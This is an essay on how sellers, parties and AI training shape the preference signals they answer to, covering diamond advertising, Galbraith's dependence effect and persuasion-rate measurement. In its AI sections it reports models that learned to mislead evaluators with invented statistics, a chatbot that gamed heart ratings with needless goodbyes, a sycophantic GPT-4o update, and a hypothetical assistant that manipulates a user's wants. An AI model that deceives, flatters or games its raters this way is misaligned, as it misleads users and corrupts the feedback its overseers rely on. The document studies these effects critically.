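# How sellers, parties and AI systems shape the judgments they answer to

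## Purchases, votes and ratings as signals that can be shaped

A preference signal is an observable act that someone takes as evidence of what people want, such as a purchase, a vote or a rating. Firms watch their sales and make more of what sells. Political parties watch polls and election results and adjust their programmes. AI companies collect people's ratings of their models' answers and train the models towards answers that rate well. The firm, the party and the model in training are optimizers, the systems that the signal should steer. The person who buys, votes or rates is the judge.

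This arrangement is appealing because nobody has to know in advance what people want, but the optimizer can often change the judge through advertising, political leadership or persuasive writing. Shaping is any effect of the optimizer on the judge that changes the judge's signal, intended or not. Anyone deciding how far to trust a sales figure, an election result or an approval score therefore needs to know how much of it comes from shaping.

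### A ring, a reform and a wrong answer

In 1938 the diamond company De Beers hired the advertising agency N.W. Ayer to make Americans want diamond engagement rings. *How an ad slogan brought diamonds to the masses* (Star Tribune, 2014) reports that diamond sales had been falling for two decades and that most people considered diamonds an extravagance for the wealthy. The agency bought magazine advertisements and employed a "Diamond Lady", Gladys Babson Hannaford, who gave hundreds of talks a year and encouraged young women to demand a diamond from their future fiancés. *The history of diamond engagement rings* (Blakemore, 2024) describes the aim as turning diamonds into a "psychological necessity". In 1951 Ayer told De Beers that jewellers no longer considered a girl engaged unless she had a diamond ring. Eight in ten American brides eventually received one, though sources disagree on whether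 the figure is for 1951 or 1965.

The political case comes from Denmark, where the prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen of the Liberal Party, used his 2011 New Year's speech to propose abolishing a popular early retirement scheme that his party had until then supported. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, surveyed the same panel of citizens about the policy before and after the speech. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for abolition among the party's voters rose from 0.69 to 0.87, according to Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow*, an account from the researchers' own faculty. Voters of other parties did not change their opinions. A party leader who polled supporters only after the speech would have found them strongly in favour, without seeing that their support had just risen.

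*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from AI. The researchers trained a small language model on predicted human approval and then had people check its work. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals, which are free to read. The model chose the wrong option, that publishers' funds would increase, and supported it with made-up economic statistics. The evaluator, who had three minutes and a long passage to consult, agreed and gave the statistics as a reason.

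### What the loop does to the evidence

All three cases follow the same loop. The optimizer presents the judge with a product and its advertising, a policy and the speech that announces it, or an answer and the argument for it. The judge responds with a signal. The optimizer, or whoever controls it, then adjusts towards whatever drew the better response, and the loop repeats. A better product and a more receptive judge both raise the signal, so nothing in the loop distinguishes between them.

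Sellers and party leaders adjust their own behavior, while a training procedure adjusts a model's. De Beers paid for its campaign to change what people wanted, and a party leader usually knows that a speech may move supporters. A model can influence its ratings without any such plan, because training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If raters approve of made-up statistics, those become more likely too.

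Raters' approval should be weaker evidence that an answer is right when the model can influence their judgment. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that raters approve 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 60%, and an approved answer has a 75% chance of being right. Now suppose the model gets better at defending its mistakes, so that raters approve 60% of the wrong answers, but half of its answers are still right. Overall approval rises to 75%, which would look like improvement to a developer who tracked only that figure, but the chance that an approved answer is right falls to 60%.

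A signal is informative to the extent that it would have been different if the facts had been different. If people approve an answer whether or not it is right, their approval is no evidence that it is right. Likewise, if a party's supporters would endorse either of two opposite policies once their leader announced it, their endorsement is poor evidence of which policy is better.

Influence need not make judges worse. A model that lays out a correct proof may help a rater catch errors, and a party may tell voters something true about the public finances. Rune Slothuus, one of the two Danish researchers, thinks that parties mostly inform their voters and that voters do not blindly follow, and he may well be right. But even an informed judge is no longer an independent check on whoever informed them, because the quality of the judgment now depends partly on the quality of that information.

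### Preferences that come from the process

Economists call a preference endogenous when it is formed partly by the process that is supposed to respond to it. They usually assume instead that people arrive at the market with their wants already in place, and that the market serves those wants well or badly. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, traces this assumption back to Thomas Hobbes, who asked his readers to consider men as if they had sprung from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown. But if an institution changes what people want, their satisfaction with the result partly reflects that change. Bowles concludes that one can neither predict nor coherently evaluate the effects of a new policy without allowing for this.

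John Kenneth Galbraith's "dependence effect" is a narrower claim about production and advertising. Bowles's subject is wider, and he is cautious about advertising. Where empirical studies exist, he writes, other influences on preferences look at least as powerful as deliberate persuasion. People also pick up tastes from exposure, conformity and the work they do. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* presents a mathematical model of incomplete markets in which people's attitudes to risk depend on how much market risk they have faced, even though nobody persuades them. So showing that a preference is endogenous does not show that a particular firm or party created it.

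Bowles also supplies a test for whether a preference has changed. He treats a preference as a reason for behaviour that a person carries from one situation to another. Institutions often change behaviour through prices, rules and penalties without changing what people want. A shopper who buys a brand only while it is on offer has responded to the price. If she keeps buying it at full price, in other shops, years later, the offer may have changed what she likes.

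### How ratings train a model

Most readers know roughly how sales steer a firm and votes steer a party. The AI loop needs more explanation.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts from a language model that can already write fluent text. People read two of its answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use a large set of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the standard Bradley–Terry form, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

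P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first. If the first leads by one point, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers often add a penalty to keep the language model from changing too much during this training.

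The reward model stands in for human raters because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. Wen and colleagues point out that three things can then differ: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. Developers want correct answers, but training rewards a high score. Sometimes a model produces text that scores well but that any human reader would reject at a glance. This is a fault in the reward model and doesn't change anyone's judgment. Shaping occurs when the high-scoring answer also persuades the human reader, as the invented statistics did.

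Developers have since added other sources of training data, including text generated from written principles. But human feedback "continues to play a central role", according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

A developer can also train on the reactions of ordinary users instead of hired raters. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the company's chatbot. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart, then combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with randomly assigned users, the version trained with the most weight on the heart score received 28% more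 hearts than the version trained without it.

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to help train an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it affirmed what users believed or wanted to hear even when that was wrong. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes probably combined to cause the problem, and the ratings had helped to weaken the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A small trial before release had raised no alarm, and the users who took part seemed to like the model.

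### Reports, beliefs and wants

Shaping can change what a judge reports, believes or wants. Sharma and colleagues illustrate all three with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the land is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there, which changes her beliefs. It might pressure her into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection, which changes what she wants, or at least what she thinks she wants. Or she might keep her beliefs and values but ask the chatbot to draft her public comment. If the draft misstates her position and she sends it anyway, only her report has changed.

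The Meta experiment includes a minor example of a changed report. Users tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained most heavily on hearts began to say goodbye when users weren't leaving. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and its helpfulness score fell. These goodbyes can't account for much of the 28% rise in hearts. If messages with "bye" were also about twice as likely to get a heart in the live test, the additional ones would explain only two or three points of the rise. The model had also become more cheerful, and users may have enjoyed that.

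Bowles illustrates a changed belief with aspirin. He takes it because he dislikes pain and believes the pill will relieve it. A seller who convinced him that a sugar pill works equally well would get the sale without changing what he wants. Similarly, the evaluator who accepted the made-up statistics still wanted to find the correct answer.

Changed wants are harder to identify. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a woman, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, which can happen without anyone telling her anything false. She now approves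 of the assistant, although this outcome would have horrified her when she made the original request.

In real cases, changes in belief are rarely easy to separate from changes in preference. Ayer's advertising referred to an "engagement diamond tradition" that did not exist, so a false belief about the past helped create the desire for a ring. The change in the Danish voters' average score could mean that they learned something about the deficit, came to care less about early retirement, or answered the survey out of loyalty. Carroll and colleagues combine preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single variable, the person's "cognitive state". This is reasonable for working out what a training method rewards, since any change that raises the rating counts, but it is less helpful for choosing a remedy. True information can correct a false belief about scrubland, but it may not make someone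 who has stopped caring about forests care again.

The distinction also affects whether judges will notice and object. Sharma and colleagues compared the share of thumbs-up ratings across different kinds of Claude conversation. The share was above average where the transcript showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average where the transcript showed that a user had acted on the chatbot's words or value judgments against their own values, and these transcripts often contained expressions of regret. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. But the pattern makes sense, because users who don't know they have been misled have no reason to mark the chatbot down for it, while those who regret a message they sent do.

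### The same sales, two explanations

It can be hard to tell how much of a signal the optimizer produced. De Beers credited its advertising for the demand for diamond engagement rings, but *Rings and Promises* (Brinig, 1990) credits a change in the law. Until the 1930s, an American woman could sue a man who broke off their engagement, and the damages were larger if the couple had slept together, because the loss of her virginity hurt her prospects of marrying anyone else. From 1935, many states abolished these suits. An expensive ring, which she could keep if he left, then served as a kind of bond. Brinig found that diamond imports began to rise four years before De Beers's national campaign. In her statistical analysis, the share of the population living in states that had abolished the suits strongly predicted imports, while advertising was not a significant predictor.

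Brinig's timing argument is good, but her result on advertising is weaker. She had no figures for what De Beers spent, so she could record only whether a campaign was running. Her import series also switches from cut to uncut stones in 1939, the year she says the campaign began, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the advertising from that of the switch. Advertising was still associated with higher prices in her analysis, as one would expect if it had made people want diamonds more. Both explanations may be partly right, and sales figures alone cannot show how much each contributed.

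The Danish researchers had stronger evidence because they could compare the party's supporters with similar citizens whose own party had not moved. Meta's evidence was stronger still because it randomly assigned users to different versions of its chatbot. But its 28% figure measures only the effect of adding training on hearts. The comparison version had already been trained on human judgments of helpfulness, and the experiment cannot show how many of that version's hearts came from better answers and how many from being good at pleasing people.

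## Separating the two claims in Galbraith's dependence effect

John Kenneth Galbraith's *The Affluent Society* (1958) conflates two questions in what it calls the dependence effect. The first is what causes people to want a product, such as whether advertising or a change in the law led Americans to buy diamond rings. The second is whether, if advertising was the cause, the rings matter less to the people who want them, or their sales are a weaker reason to mine diamonds. Some of Galbraith's critics have answered only one of these questions while believing they had refuted the whole argument.

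### Galbraith's argument

Galbraith, an economist at Harvard, asked why a country as rich as the United States still treated producing more goods as urgent. Economists already held that the more people have of something, the less they value an additional unit. Since people presumably buy the most important things first, extra production should matter less as a country grows richer. But economists avoided this conclusion by refusing to compare a person's satisfactions at different times. In Galbraith's example, a man who once gained a decent diet and a roof that didn't leak now gains cable television and eccentric loafers. He has changed since then, so nobody can prove that the loafers satisfy him less than the dry roof did. Galbraith thought this argument offended common sense but conceded that he could not disprove it. He instead challenged the assumption that economists can take consumers'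 wants as given, without asking how they arose.

In numbered form, his argument is roughly this:

1. A want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it.
2. In an affluent society, production creates many of the wants it satisfies, passively through emulation and actively through advertising and salesmanship.
3. So many of the wants that production satisfies are not urgent.
4. So nobody can defend that production by pointing to the urgency of those wants.

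Emulation means that people come to want what their neighbours buy. Galbraith drew here on the economist James Duesenberry, who had argued that Americans' desire for superior goods had become self-sustaining because their society prized a rising standard of living. In a note to later editions, Galbraith added a statistical study by Hendrik Houthakker and Lester Taylor, who found that past consumption explained more of the current demand for most products than price or income did. This is weak support, since people may keep buying coffee because they discovered that they like it.

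Galbraith saw advertising as the more direct link between production and wants. Later editions of *The Affluent Society* put American spending on it at about $110 billion in 1987, and he thought any theory of demand had to account for so large a sum. He admitted that firms spend some of this money to win customers from rivals. The spending also reflects what firms hope advertising will do, which may be more than it does.

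To explain what is wrong with wants of this kind, Galbraith imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion, sometimes for silk shirts, sometimes for chamber pots or orange squash. We would have every reason to applaud an effort to find him these goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and trying to satisfy them made them more active, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

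Galbraith states his conclusion at two very different strengths. In his formal definition of the dependence effect, he says that one can no longer assume people are better off at a higher level of production, because they may only be as well off as before. Shortly afterwards he argues that the demand for a substantial part of output would not exist unless someone contrived it, so the utility of that part, apart from advertising and salesmanship, is zero. This second claim is that more production doesn't help people, whereas the first only removes a reason for thinking that it does.

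Premise 1 is evaluative and implies that a want counts for less if somebody else created it. Premise 2 is a causal claim about the extent to which production creates the wants it satisfies. Either could be true without the other. Someone might believe that advertising accounts for nearly every sale of bottled water and that the people who drink it benefit as much as they do from anything else they buy. Someone else might think manufactured wants are worthless but doubt that manufacturers often succeed in creating them. An experiment could measure how many bottles a campaign sold, but it wouldn't settle whether those sales did the buyers any good.

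### Hayek on acquired tastes

The best-known reply came from Friedrich Hayek, an economist and defender of free markets, in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). Hayek agreed that most wants do not arise spontaneously, but denied that this shows they are unimportant. Our innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, he wrote, and we learn to desire everything else because we see other people enjoying it. He used literature as an example. Nobody felt a need for it before anyone produced it. His own taste for the novels of Jane Austen, Anthony Trollope and C. P. Snow did not originate with him, and schools deliberately instil such tastes, sometimes employing writers to do it. If only original wants mattered, he argued, literature, music, painting and most of the amenities of civilised life would be worth very little.

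This defeats premise 1 as Galbraith worded it, but not the causal claim, because a taste for Austen is itself a want that production created.

But the example works because readers already have good reasons, other than sales figures, to think that literature matters. Those reasons come from reading, from seeing what books have done for others, and from long arguments about which books are good. If people knew only that children whom schools had taught to want novels went on to want them, that would hardly justify the lessons.

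Galbraith had another argument that contrived wants are weak. Nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food, so if advertising can create a want, the person must already be far removed from physical need. Hayek had a counterexample to this too. Europeans of his generation knew people who went without enough food so that they could dress respectably. These people cared intensely about what others thought of them even though they were hungry. The inference also fails in medicine. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a person who needs treatment may want it only because a health campaign persuaded her to get tested.

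### A weaker premise

Galbraith did not need premise 1, and his own examples count against it. In one, demons instil in a man a passion for silk shirts. The want comes from outside him, yet Galbraith would applaud the effort to supply the shirts. He also writes that one can make an admirable case for satisfying wants with "bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins". David Henderson, in his entry on Galbraith for the reference site Econlib, points out that many admirers missed this and thought the book attacked conspicuous consumption.

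Galbraith objects to wants that arise from the very process of satisfying them. He needs only the weaker premise that a want is not evidence in favour of the process that created it. His story about a town doctor fits this premise much better than premise 1. A humanitarian keeps raising money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the doctor is knocking over pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full. The injured pedestrians need those beds as urgently as anyone could, but full wards are still a bad argument for a bigger hospital, because the town could stop the doctor.

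If the weaker premise replaces premise 1, the argument no longer includes the claim that contrived wants are not urgent. It still follows that nobody can defend production by pointing to wants it created, and Hayek's novels are no longer a counterexample to that conclusion. Someone can think Austen's books are among the best things anyone has made without treating a publisher's success in promoting them as evidence of it.

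Even the weaker premise is too strong if it allows no exceptions. Schools try to instil a taste for many authors, and people keep reading some of them for decades after the lessons stop but drop others. Which tastes last depends partly on the books, so a lasting taste is some evidence about the books.

Galbraith's figure of zero doesn't follow from the weaker premise either. Suppose a woman's contentment is 10 on some scale before she sees an advertisement for a car, and wanting the car lowers it to 8. If buying the car returns her to 10, the purchase gains her 2 points, but the advertisement and the purchase together gain her nothing. Galbraith means this case when he writes that production "only fills a void that it has itself created". If the car takes her to 13, she ends up 3 points better off than if she had never seen the advertisement, as a new reader of Austen might end up better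 off for having discovered the novels. She buys the car in both cases, so her purchase shows that she prefers having the car to going on wanting it, but not whether her case is Galbraith's or Hayek's.

An economist who objects to these numbers because he refuses to compare satisfactions over time cannot claim that the sale left her better off than she was before the advertisement. Galbraith's cautious conclusion requires only that this claim can't be made. The bold conclusion needs evidence that people typically end up back where they started. Robert Whaples, an economist who rejects Galbraith's politics, reads later research as suggesting that rising consumption still brings gains in well-being, but smaller and smaller ones.

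Once the woman wants the car, denying it to her leaves her at 8. So the argument supports fewer campaigns more clearly than it supports withholding goods from people who already want them.

### Whether producers determine what people want

The other half of Hayek's reply is about causes. He noticed that Galbraith avoided the word "determine" and wrote instead that wants are "dependent on" production or are its "fruits". Such phrases are true if they mean only that people choose from what they see on offer. Hayek thought they were meant to suggest that producers deliberately decide what consumers will want, and he denied that. Every producer tries to win customers over, but his success also depends on what his rivals do and on many influences that no producer controls. The consumer still chooses among the competing offers. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity"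 if producers could determine what people want.

Hayek's concession is hard to reconcile with his argument about literature. If the origin of a want never affected its importance, it would not matter whether producers determined it. Hayek apparently accepted that it does matter when the supplier of the goods also controls the desire for them. He and Galbraith therefore disagreed less than the title of Hayek's essay suggests, and much of their remaining disagreement was over how much control producers have.

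Hayek is persuasive about the individual firm but less so about production as a whole, which was Galbraith's subject. Rival car makers may cancel out one another's efforts to sell a particular model while jointly persuading people to want newer cars, and none of them has any reason to advertise parks or shorter working hours. Hayek himself wrote that producers' "joint but uncoordinated efforts" form one element of the environment that shapes wants, but he didn't say how large an element. Advertising can also make a firm's sales weaker evidence of what people would want without it, even if the firm doesn't fully control their wants. For example, a campaign could produce a fifth of a firm's sales without determining what anyone wants.

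He also expected other consumers to protect people from advertisers. Even if each consumer faced pressure from only one producer, he argued, the more powerful example of other consumers would soon offset any harm. This might happen if those consumers have tried the product and found it poor. But as he had just observed, people whom a producer has swayed also become an example to others. An engaged woman who shows her friends a diamond ring passes on the jeweller's message more convincingly than a magazine advertisement could.

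Murray Rothbard, in *Professor Galbraith and the Sin of Affluence*, a section of *Man, Economy, and State* (1962), went further than Hayek and denied that advertising can create wants at all. He argued that it can only try to persuade, because each person must adopt for himself the values on which he acts. He also asked how Galbraith could have escaped the influence of advertisements to write a book denouncing them, if they determined what people want. This is a good reply to anyone who believes that advertising works on everybody, but Galbraith needs only the claim that more people want a product after a campaign than would have wanted it otherwise. People can adopt a value for themselves and still do so because of a campaign. The Danish voters who came to support their party's new policy on early retirement presumably felt that the opinion was their own.

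Rothbard had better arguments about what firms would find profitable. He argued that creating a desire from nothing is expensive and uncertain, so a business should prefer to find out what people already want. If people dislike scrubbing, it will sell a cleanser that needs no rubbing and advertise that. He asked why companies would pay for market research, or ever fear losses, if they could make people want whatever they chose to produce. The failure of Ford's radically designed Edsel in the 1950s supports him, and economics textbooks cited it against Galbraith. In 1967 Galbraith wrote that General Motors, which made about half of America's cars, in effect decreed what shape a car should be. But by 2005, according to Econlib, its market share had fallen by more than half.

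These cases rule out the idea that a large firm can sell anything it likes. They don't show that its advertising has no effect, since General Motors might have lost more customers without it. Market research is also ambiguous evidence, because firms use it to learn both which products people want and which advertisements work.

Rothbard also thought that consumers had a quick defence against false advertising. A buyer who finds that a no-rub cleanser needs rubbing will not buy it again, whereas a voter has no comparable test of a political promise. The test works for cleansers because the buyer can judge the result for herself. But diamond advertising promised that other people would take a ring as proof of a serious engagement. The ring passed the buyer's test because the campaign had persuaded enough people to see it that way.

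The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, published a further attack on Galbraith, *From Galbraith to Economic Freedom* by the economist Milton Friedman. In its summary, the institute complains that no scientific study had validated Galbraith's analysis and that his theory had produced no successful predictions. This was a fair criticism of the causal claim. Galbraith had cited advertising budgets and other economists' remarks about emulation, but he had not estimated how much demand would disappear if the advertising stopped. Researchers have since tried to measure this in the field.

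Galbraith believed he had won in the end. In his introduction to the 1998 edition, he observed that the Edsel seemed to have vanished from the textbooks, and judged that economists now accepted the consumer to be "less than sovereign". Perhaps they did, but Hayek could have accepted that much in 1961, and it falls well short of establishing a utility of zero.

### Later uses of the argument

Rothbard also objected that Galbraith had no standard for deciding which wants are created and which are legitimate. This is a serious objection to premise 1, because almost every want would fail the test of originality. Under the weaker premise, the test is whether the person would have wanted the product without the campaign. That may be hard to find out, but it is a question of fact, and answering it doesn't require deciding which wants are legitimate.

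Rothbard saw that the same standard applies to governments. Public agencies promote their own programmes through campaigns that taxpayers must fund. Galbraith hoped that more spending on education would spread intellectual and artistic tastes, which would also create wants. He conceded in a note that arms suppliers manage much of the military's demand, but he did not apply the point to the public services he favoured. Discounting the demand for cars because car makers advertised them does not show that people would benefit more from schools. The case for schools has to rest on something other than demand that schools created.

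In *The Dependence Effect, Consumption and Happiness* (2008), Amitava Dutt defended Galbraith against three objections: that firms cannot create wants without consumers' consent, that people may be better off consuming more even if firms did create their wants, and that higher consumption helps by raising demand across the economy. He drew partly on research into income and happiness. That research is a sensible source for answering the second objection in particular, because a person's happiness is evidence, separate from her purchases, of whether consuming more makes her better off. But a seller who can change what she wants may also change what she is content with, which would weaken this evidence.

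The philosopher Alexander Douglas offers a more ambitious defence in *Contrived desires, affluence, and welfare* (2016). The British economist A. C. Pigou had argued that wealth should be redistributed because money does more good for the poor than for the rich. Critics objected that nobody can prove how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. Douglas thinks the dependence effect gives Galbraith a way around this objection. If a rich woman's last purchases serve only contrived wants, and a contrived want is a mistake about what she really prefers, then taxing away the money for those purchases leaves her no worse off by her own standards. Giving that money to a poor man is then a gain, and showing this doesn't require comparing her satisfaction with his.

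Treating contrived wants as mistakes answers Hayek, since someone who learns to love Austen has made no mistake. It is harder to reconcile with Galbraith's text, where advertising creates new wants and does not merely confuse people about their old ones. The approach also does not fully avoid comparing people. Douglas admits that a real tax would probably keep the rich woman from satisfying some genuine wants too, but replies that these could hardly be so much more urgent than the poor man's as to cancel the benefit. That is very plausible, but it compares two people's satisfactions.

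Philosophers have also asked whether it matters how advertising creates a desire. Robert Arrington, in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, examined techniques such as exaggerated praise and subliminal messages, and concluded that advertising neither inherently nor frequently violates consumers' autonomy. Roger Crisp, in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, answered that persuasive advertising overrides autonomy because it manipulates people without their knowledge and removes the possibility of a decision. Crisp's test would explain why a literature lesson seems more acceptable than a subliminal message, even though both create wants. The pupil can think about the book and decide that it bores her. But an autonomous purchase may still be a poor signal, because the buyer may have calmly accepted the seller's case without hearing any other.

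## Calculating how much of a signal the optimizer produced

Calculating how much of the demand for a product its sellers created requires comparing what people bought with what the same people would have bought if the sellers had acted differently. Nobody can observe the second quantity, the counterfactual signal, so it has to be estimated. The hard parts are choosing which alternative to compare with and finding people whose behaviour can be used to estimate what buyers would have done under it.

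The calculation has five steps:

1. Name the signal. "Sales" might mean packets sold, the share of households that buy, or a brand's share of the market, and a campaign can change one of these without changing the others.
2. Name the shaping. It has to be something the optimizer could have done differently, such as a particular campaign, speech or training run.
3. Choose the counterfactual, by saying what would have happened instead.
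4. Estimate the difference between the observed signal and the counterfactual one.
5. Report how uncertain that estimate is.

Dividing the difference by the observed signal gives the produced share:

produced share = (s1 − s0) / s1

Here s1 is the observed signal and s0 is the counterfactual signal. In the earlier example, the model gets better at defending its mistakes, so raters' approval rises from 60% to 75% although its answers are no more accurate. The produced share is (75 − 60)/75, or 20%.

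The share of a signal that the optimizer produced is the increase divided by the new total. Meta's chatbot received 28% more hearts than a comparison version when the company trained it with the most weight on hearts. It received 128 hearts for every 100 the other version received, so the change in training accounts for 28/128 of its hearts, or 22%. Some of that 22% may not come from shaping users' judgments, because some of the new answers may have been better. Isolating the shaping would require a comparison that holds the quality of the answers fixed.

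The formula also needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Among the Danish prime minister's supporters, average support for abolishing early retirement rose from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Support among other parties' voters did not change, so 0.69 is a reasonable counterfactual, and the formula gives 21%. But the same answers could equally be scored as opposition to abolition, which fell from 0.31 to 0.13, and the formula would then give minus 138%. For an attitude scale like this one, the plain difference of 0.18 is the better figure to report.

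### The persuasion rate

The produced share describes the signal. It doesn't show how well a message worked on the people who received it. For that, the economists DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News effect*, introduced the persuasion rate. It is the percentage of people who changed their behaviour, among those who received a message and would not have acted that way without it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of field evidence, give the formula as

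f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

T is a group the persuader targets and C is a control group. In each group, y is the share of people who take the action and e is the share who receive the message. The last term, y0, is the share who would take the action if nobody received the message. Dividing by eT − eC adjusts for the message reaching only some of its targets. Dividing by 1 − y0 leaves out people who would have acted anyway.

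Suppose a campaign reaches 60% of the households in a town, and 33% of the town's households buy the product. In a similar town without the campaign, 30% buy it. The produced share is 3/33, or about 9%. The persuasion rate is (3/60)/0.70, or about 7%.

Counting households shows how the two figures are related. Out of every 100 households, the campaign reached 60. If those 60 are typical, 18 would have bought the product anyway and 42 would not. The campaign won over 3 of the 42, or 7%. Those 3 are 9% of the 33 buyers among all 100 households.

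The persuasion rate and the produced share can differ by much more than this. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point in a population where 80% already vote. If only a tenth of the targets received the letter, its persuasion rate is 50%. But the produced share is 1/81, or about 1%, because 80 of every 81 voters would have turned out without it. The persuasion rate is the right figure for a campaign manager choosing between letters and phone calls, and the produced share is the right one for deciding how far to trust the turnout figure.

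Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, call the persuasion rate the "forward" rate and pair it with a "backward" rate. Among people who received the message and took the action, the backward rate is the fraction who would not have acted without the message. It has the same form as the produced share but leaves out buyers the message never reached. In the invented town, the campaign reached 21 of the 33 buyers and persuaded 3 of those 21 to buy, so the backward rate is 14%.

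These calculations treat the net change as the number of people persuaded, which is correct only if the message put nobody off. If the campaign had won over 5 households and driven away 2, purchases would still have risen from 30% to 33%. The produced share would still be 9%, because it is a net figure, but 5 of the 33 buyers, or 15%, would have bought because of the campaign. Jun and Lee therefore treat the simple ratios as lower bounds on the two persuasion rates when a backlash is possible.

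Errors in the exposure figure also matter more for the persuasion rate than for the produced share. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that the arrival of Fox News on local cable raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. This meant the channel had persuaded 3% to 28% of its viewers, depending on how they measured its audience. In a town where Republicans won half the vote, the produced share would be about 1% whichever audience measure they used.

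Researchers often don't know y0 and use the control group's behaviour, yC, in its place. DellaVigna and Gentzkow note that this is safe if few people in the control group received the message or if it had little effect. Otherwise, as Jun and Lee (2018) point out in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, the estimated persuasion rate can even exceed 100%. Suppose that a message persuades 60% of the people it reaches, but that 80% of the control group hears it anyway. The message has then already persuaded many people in the control group, but the approximation treats them as people who never needed persuading, and gives a persuasion rate of 115%.

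Even a correct rate may apply only to the people the message reached. In the invented town, 28 of the 70 households that would not have bought the product never saw the campaign. The persuasion rate for all 70 could be anywhere from 3/70, or 4%, if the campaign would have won over none of those 28, to 31/70, or 44%, if it would have won over all of them. A firm planning to extend the campaign to those households shouldn't assume that 7% of them will respond.

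### Estimating the missing signal

A randomised experiment usually gives the best estimate of s0, because chance decides who receives the message, so the control group is otherwise similar. A small experiment can still leave the estimate imprecise. If 33% of households buy and the experiment puts s0 between 28% and 32%, the produced share could be anything from 3% to 15%. Reporting only the central estimate of 9% would hide that uncertainty.

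Without an experiment, researchers often compare two groups and assume that they would have changed in parallel. Suppose that support for a policy among a party's voters rises from 20% to 33% after their leader endorses it, while support among other voters rises from 50% to 60%. If the party's voters would have gained the same ten points without the endorsement, s0 is 30% and the produced share is 9%. If their support would instead have grown in the same proportion, by a fifth, s0 is 24% and the produced share is 27%. Both assumptions fit the four percentages, so Jun and Lee present their estimates on two such scales side by side.

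Sometimes no comparison group is good enough, and the answer has to be a range. In *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, Jun and Lee (2025) studied televised election debates. They replaced the assumption that viewers and non-viewers would have changed in parallel with weaker assumptions about the direction of certain effects, which yield only limits on the persuasion rate. Even the upper limits were modest, which is enough for someone who only needs to know whether debates sway a large part of the audience.

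### Choosing the counterfactual

Two brands sell bottled water to 100 people, who would split evenly between them if neither advertised. Each brand's advertising wins 10 of the other's buyers. The brands still sell to 50 people each, but 20 people now drink a different brand. If only one brand stopped advertising, it would lose the 10 buyers it had won and its rival would keep the 10 it had taken, so the brand that stopped would have 40 buyers.

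An experiment in which one brand stops advertising would therefore show an effect of 10 buyers. Comparing market shares with and without all the advertising would give 0, and counting the people whose choice changed would give 20. All three figures are correct, but they have different uses. The first brand's finance director needs the 10, since she can cancel only her own campaign. A shopkeeper deciding how much of each brand to stock if all the advertising stopped can use the 0. Anyone who treats each purchase as evidence of that buyer's own taste needs the 20, because that many of the 100 buyers would have chosen the other brand without the advertising.

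*Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) found that the total amount of advertising in presidential campaigns barely affected turnout, but that advertising shifted the candidates' shares of the vote. A researcher who looked only at turnout might have concluded that the advertisements had no effect.

The bottled-water example assumes that all 100 people would buy bottled water without any advertising. If 40 of them would drink tap water instead, each brand would sell to only 30 people in a world where neither advertised, and its produced share would be 20/50, or 40%. The comparison with that world matters most for Galbraith's argument. A brand that stopped advertising alone might see little of this effect, because its rival would keep persuading people that tap water is not good enough.

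Experiments seldom create a world in which no optimizer influences anyone. A firm can switch off its own advertising but not its competitors'. A platform can switch off more, because it carries messages from many advertisers. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram Before the 2020 US Election* (Allcott et al., 2025) reports an experiment that removed all political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the last six weeks of the campaign. It detected no effect on political knowledge or polarisation. But these users could still see television advertisements and talk to friends whose feeds contained political advertisements. The candidates had also planned their campaigns expecting everyone else to see the advertisements.

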